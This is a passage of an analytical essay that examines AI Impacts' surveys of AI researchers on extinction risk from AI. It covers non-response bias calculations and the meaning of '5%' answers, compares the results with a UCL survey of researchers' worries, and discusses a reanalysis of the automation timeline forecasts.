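In her Freethink essay, Weiss-Blatt asks reporters who cover warnings about AI to say who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. Printing the question in full would have corrected most of these errors, whereas a sentence about AI Impacts' funders would have informed readers without correcting any.

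### Whether the concern is mainstream

Grace later accepted part of this criticism. In the FAQ, published in October 2025, she writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. Some respondents described other kinds of disaster in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. If many respondents had something else in mind, she says, summarising the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead people about how bad an outcome researchers fear. She adds that it could also mislead them about the cause, because the two phrases may bring different causes to mind.

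In 2024, Mowshowitz instead took the results to show that existential risk was "a highly mainstream concern within the field", and said that anyone who described it as fringe either hadn't done the homework or was lying. He quoted the election forecaster Nate Silver, who also said these were not fringe positions. Silver disclosed that he had done a little unpaid consulting on the survey.

Their view is compatible with Grace's concession if the concern in question is extinction or a comparable loss of human power. That concern clearly isn't fringe among the respondents. Even so, most respondents did not want AI slowed down. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose a faster pace than the current one and 35% a slower one. They also asked 671 people how far public concerns about future AI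 risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question covered every kind of risk, so the answers don't show what respondents thought of fears about extinction in particular, but this is the survey finding closest to Weiss-Blatt's own view of the public debate.

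## 2024 to 2026: who answered, and what their 5% means

Weiss-Blatt's complaint that only 149 or 162 people answered the extinction questions doesn't apply to the 2023 edition, where 2,637 people answered them. But more than 15,000 invited researchers did not respond. Other critics asked whether those researchers are less worried, and whether people who write "5%" mean one chance in twenty.

### When a low response rate matters

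A response rate of 15% does not bias a survey by itself. If researchers had decided at random whether to take part, the 2,778 who did would represent the others very well. Non-response bias arises only when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't.

The bias that nonresponse adds to an average equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between respondents' and nonrespondents' averages. Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%. If the 85% who did not respond would also have averaged 9%, the bias is zero. If they would have averaged 5%, the bias is 0.85 × 4, or 3.4 percentage points, and the true mean is 5.6%. A low response rate therefore increases the bias from any difference between the groups, but doesn't create that difference.

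In a discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called lilly argued that such a difference was likely. Lilly wrote that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks and may never have opened the survey. Lilly also pointed out that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, and did not accept the defence that low rates are normal for expert surveys.

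Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work, and guessed that the survey would attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". She also complained that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences. A higher response rate would not solve that problem, because AI Impacts did not invite people who publish only at those conferences.

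Grace replied to lilly that the invitation had not been specific about the topic. She also asked why lilly's impression of the field, which came from conversations with two computer science professors, should be less biased than a survey. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated how large the response bias could be. If 40% of respondents give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and such people were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. He thought an effect that strong was implausible for a survey described as being about progress in AI, and that a factor of about 1.5 was more realistic. The true share would then be between 30% and 50%, depending on which group was more likely to respond.

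### People who left partway through

On 31 October 2025 Grace published the FAQ on the survey's method, partly to keep old misunderstandings from affecting how people read the next edition. Much of the FAQ is about who answered the survey.

Item non-response, when people start a survey but skip questions or give up, could distort the results. There was little of it in 2023, when about 95% of respondents reached the end and, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts works through a worst case in which the least worried 5% dropped out before the extinction questions and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped them, and finds that the median would still be 5%.

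Grace also takes the low drop-out rate as a sign that few people declined the survey because of its subject, since anyone who objects to questions about extinction should also quit on reaching them. This is weaker evidence, because people who reached those questions had already spent most of the survey's 15 minutes and would be paid $50 for finishing. Tim van Erven disliked the extinction questions but took part anyway.

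The 95% also leaves out people who opened the survey and answered nothing. Grace and colleagues report 492 of them, 15% of everyone who opened it. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Most of them probably left for ordinary reasons. But if all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, adding them would lower the share giving it 5% or more from 57.8% to about 49%.

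### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

For the 2023 edition, the team looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Several groups were under-represented:

- **Women** were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so their absence probably raises the catastrophe figures slightly. Only about one researcher in ten was a woman, which limits the effect.
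- **People who had studied in Asia** as undergraduates responded at 84% of the base rate. Their median on the extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for people who had studied in Europe or North America, so their absence lowers the figures.
- **People in industry** were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The median was 5% in both industry and academia.
- **Authors with at least 1,000 citations** responded at 69% of the base rate, as Mitchell had guessed. Their answers to the outcomes question were close to everyone else's.

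These checks make it unlikely that an unusual mix of men, academics and junior authors among respondents produced the result. They can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to answer than unworried ones of the same sex, seniority and region, because non-respondents' views on extinction risk are unknown.

### How much selection would move the median

Christiano applied his factors to the share of people answering 10% or more. He did not apply them to the 5% median, but the calculation is short.

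In the 2023 edition, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If such people make up a share *p* of all the researchers invited, and were *k* times as likely to respond as the rest, their share among respondents is *kp* ÷ (*kp* + 1 − *p*). The median among everyone invited is below 5% when *p* is below one half. Setting *p* to one half and the share among respondents to 0.578 gives *k* = 0.578 ÷ 0.422, or about 1.37. For any larger *k*, the median among everyone invited would be below 5%.

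With an overall response rate of 15%, that would mean about 17.4% of the more worried half and 12.7% of the less worried half responded. The table shows the same calculation for stronger effects. In each column, people at or above the threshold are more likely to respond.

| Times as likely to respond | True share giving 5% or more | True share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 57.8% | 37.8% |
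| 1.37 | 50.0% | 30.7% |
| 1.5 | 47.7% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 40.6% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 16.8% |

Christiano's preferred factor of 1.5 is therefore enough to bring the median below 5% if worried researchers were more likely to respond, though nobody has shown that they were. If they were, the median might be 2% or 3% rather than close to zero, similar to the 2% in the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues.

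The finding that many researchers take the risk seriously is much harder to overturn. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, about one researcher in six would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

### Respondents who had thought little about it

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the questionnaire explained as "This has been a particular interest of mine". Grace uses this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work professionally on existential risk from AI. Those professionals could not have produced the 5% median alone. Even if everyone in the 10.3% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so did about 53% of the remaining respondents.

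Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". For some, it had come up in conversation a few times, and others could not remember thinking about it. Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal had a median of 9%.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that activists and enthusiasts answered the survey and produced the headline number. Someone who has barely considered a danger is unlikely to answer a survey to warn people about it.

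The result doesn't rule out the opposite problem, that sceptics refuse to take part. They would be missing from every subgroup of respondents, including this one. Thomas Dietterich, for one, read the questions and declined. In the 2024 edition, AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they did not want to take part, and 12 replied. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting to help campaigns to slow AI down. From this Grace estimates that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away for such reasons, though she doubts the share is that high.

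If 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 had been sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest had resembled the respondents, the true share giving 5% or more would have been about 53%, and the median would have stayed at 5%. If sceptics had made up 16% of the non-respondents, the median would have started to fall. Two of the 12 volunteers is 17%, but 12 people out of tens of thousands are far too few to show whether the share of sceptics was that high.

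Grace accepts in the FAQ that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the additional respondents answer differently. In 2024, Lilly had proposed surveying a smaller random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and offering them $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate".

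In the Forum discussion, Christiano wrote that typical machine-learning researchers have not thought very seriously about AI's impacts but intuitively find a range of bad outcomes plausible. He considered this a bigger complication than the survey's response rate.

### Whether people who write 5% mean 5%

An intuitive reaction is hard to express as a percentage, and people may write a small round number when they mean something far smaller. The main evidence is an experiment in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), which asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction. Some of them first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

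Grace and colleagues concede in the journal paper that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, although training in quantitative work may make them less susceptible. In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that it explains the 5%:

- Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. If 5% really stands for a minuscule number, it is unclear what those answers stand for.
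- Grace knows of only one experiment that has found the effect. Even if others find it too, the lower answers may not be the more accurate ones.
- If seeing other rare events drastically lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longer about AI should give lower numbers. They give similar or higher ones.

The reply about whole numbers is evidence against simple rounding, but people can reach 5% in other ways. Joshua Blake, who called the survey well done in the same Forum discussion, guessed that many people put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". He treated the published median as an upper limit on what researchers believe. Someone using 5% that way isn't rounding up from 0.0001% and may have no more exact figure in mind.

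The argument from longer thought is weaker than it looks, because people who are already worried may think about the subject more. The argument that low answers are unreliable is better, because a list of lightning strikes and similar events may pull people towards tiny numbers, just as a blank percentage box may pull them towards 5 or 10.

Karger and colleagues also asked specialists about extinction. Their AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. Both figures exclude disempowerment, and both are far above one in a million. AI Impacts could test the objection directly by giving a random group of researchers the "1 in X" format, as it already does with other wordings.

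### The University College London survey

In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers without asking for any probability of extinction. Its main question on this subject was the open-ended "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) gave the main findings, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the written answers.

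A researcher read all 3,718 answers and assigned each one to up to three categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. The team describes this result as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive.

Related worries went into other categories, including alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 8.4%, since one answer could count in more than one category. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

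The two surveys are compatible because they measured different things. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about deepfakes, which are already here. This fits AI Impacts' own results, in which respondents rated eleven scenarios and false information came first, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. The UCL result is good evidence that extinction is not researchers' greatest worry. It doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, so the subtitle of Karanam's article, "Our survey suggests not", overstates the finding.

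The samples differ as well.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 edition | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the team emailed | Authors at six leading AI venues | Authors of AI preprints from 2020 to early 2024 |
| Emails | 18,459 working addresses | 99,516 |
| People analysed | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4%) |
| Payment | $50 | None |

O'Donovan and colleagues put their response rate at 7.6%, but they count everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' rate would be almost 18% on that basis. Grace criticises the UCL survey for its 4% rate, for reporting no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, and for leaving out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. In the 2026 paper, the team explains that it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, and says that readers can assume some self-selection. Anyone who dismisses the 5% median because only 15% responded should be at least as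 cautious about the 3.4%.

The UCL team objects that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters, an approach it says reveals little about their uncertainty and "doesn't allow for alternative framings of risk or concern". The second criticism is overstated, because AI Impacts' eleven scenarios covered many other concerns and respondents could add their own. But the UCL data do support Dietterich's point that some researchers reject the assumption behind the outcomes question. Only 51% of UCL's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the UCL survey did not define, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed.

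### The reanalysis and the 2024 edition

In December 2024 AI Impacts published *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a new analysis of the 2023 data that covers timing but not the catastrophe answers. It merges the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations, which had given a 50% chance by 2047 and 2116 respectively. It also uses the median forecast instead of the mean, and draws curves that fit each person's answers exactly. The combined forecast gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

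Adamczewski merged the task and occupation forecasts because he thought that separate results let readers pick the one they prefer. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the preprint, seven gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only the task forecast, and none gave only the occupation forecast. The merged date, 2073, also has a drawback, since it lies between two contradictory answers and neither group gave it. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that merging was an improvement, and very low confidence in the switch to the median.

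He was much more confident about showing how far respondents disagreed. The middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He also released the code so that outsiders can rerun the analysis with other choices, and AI Impacts plans to use it for later editions.

The next edition is the 2024 survey. Its results had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026, when Grace's FAQ was still the newest post there.
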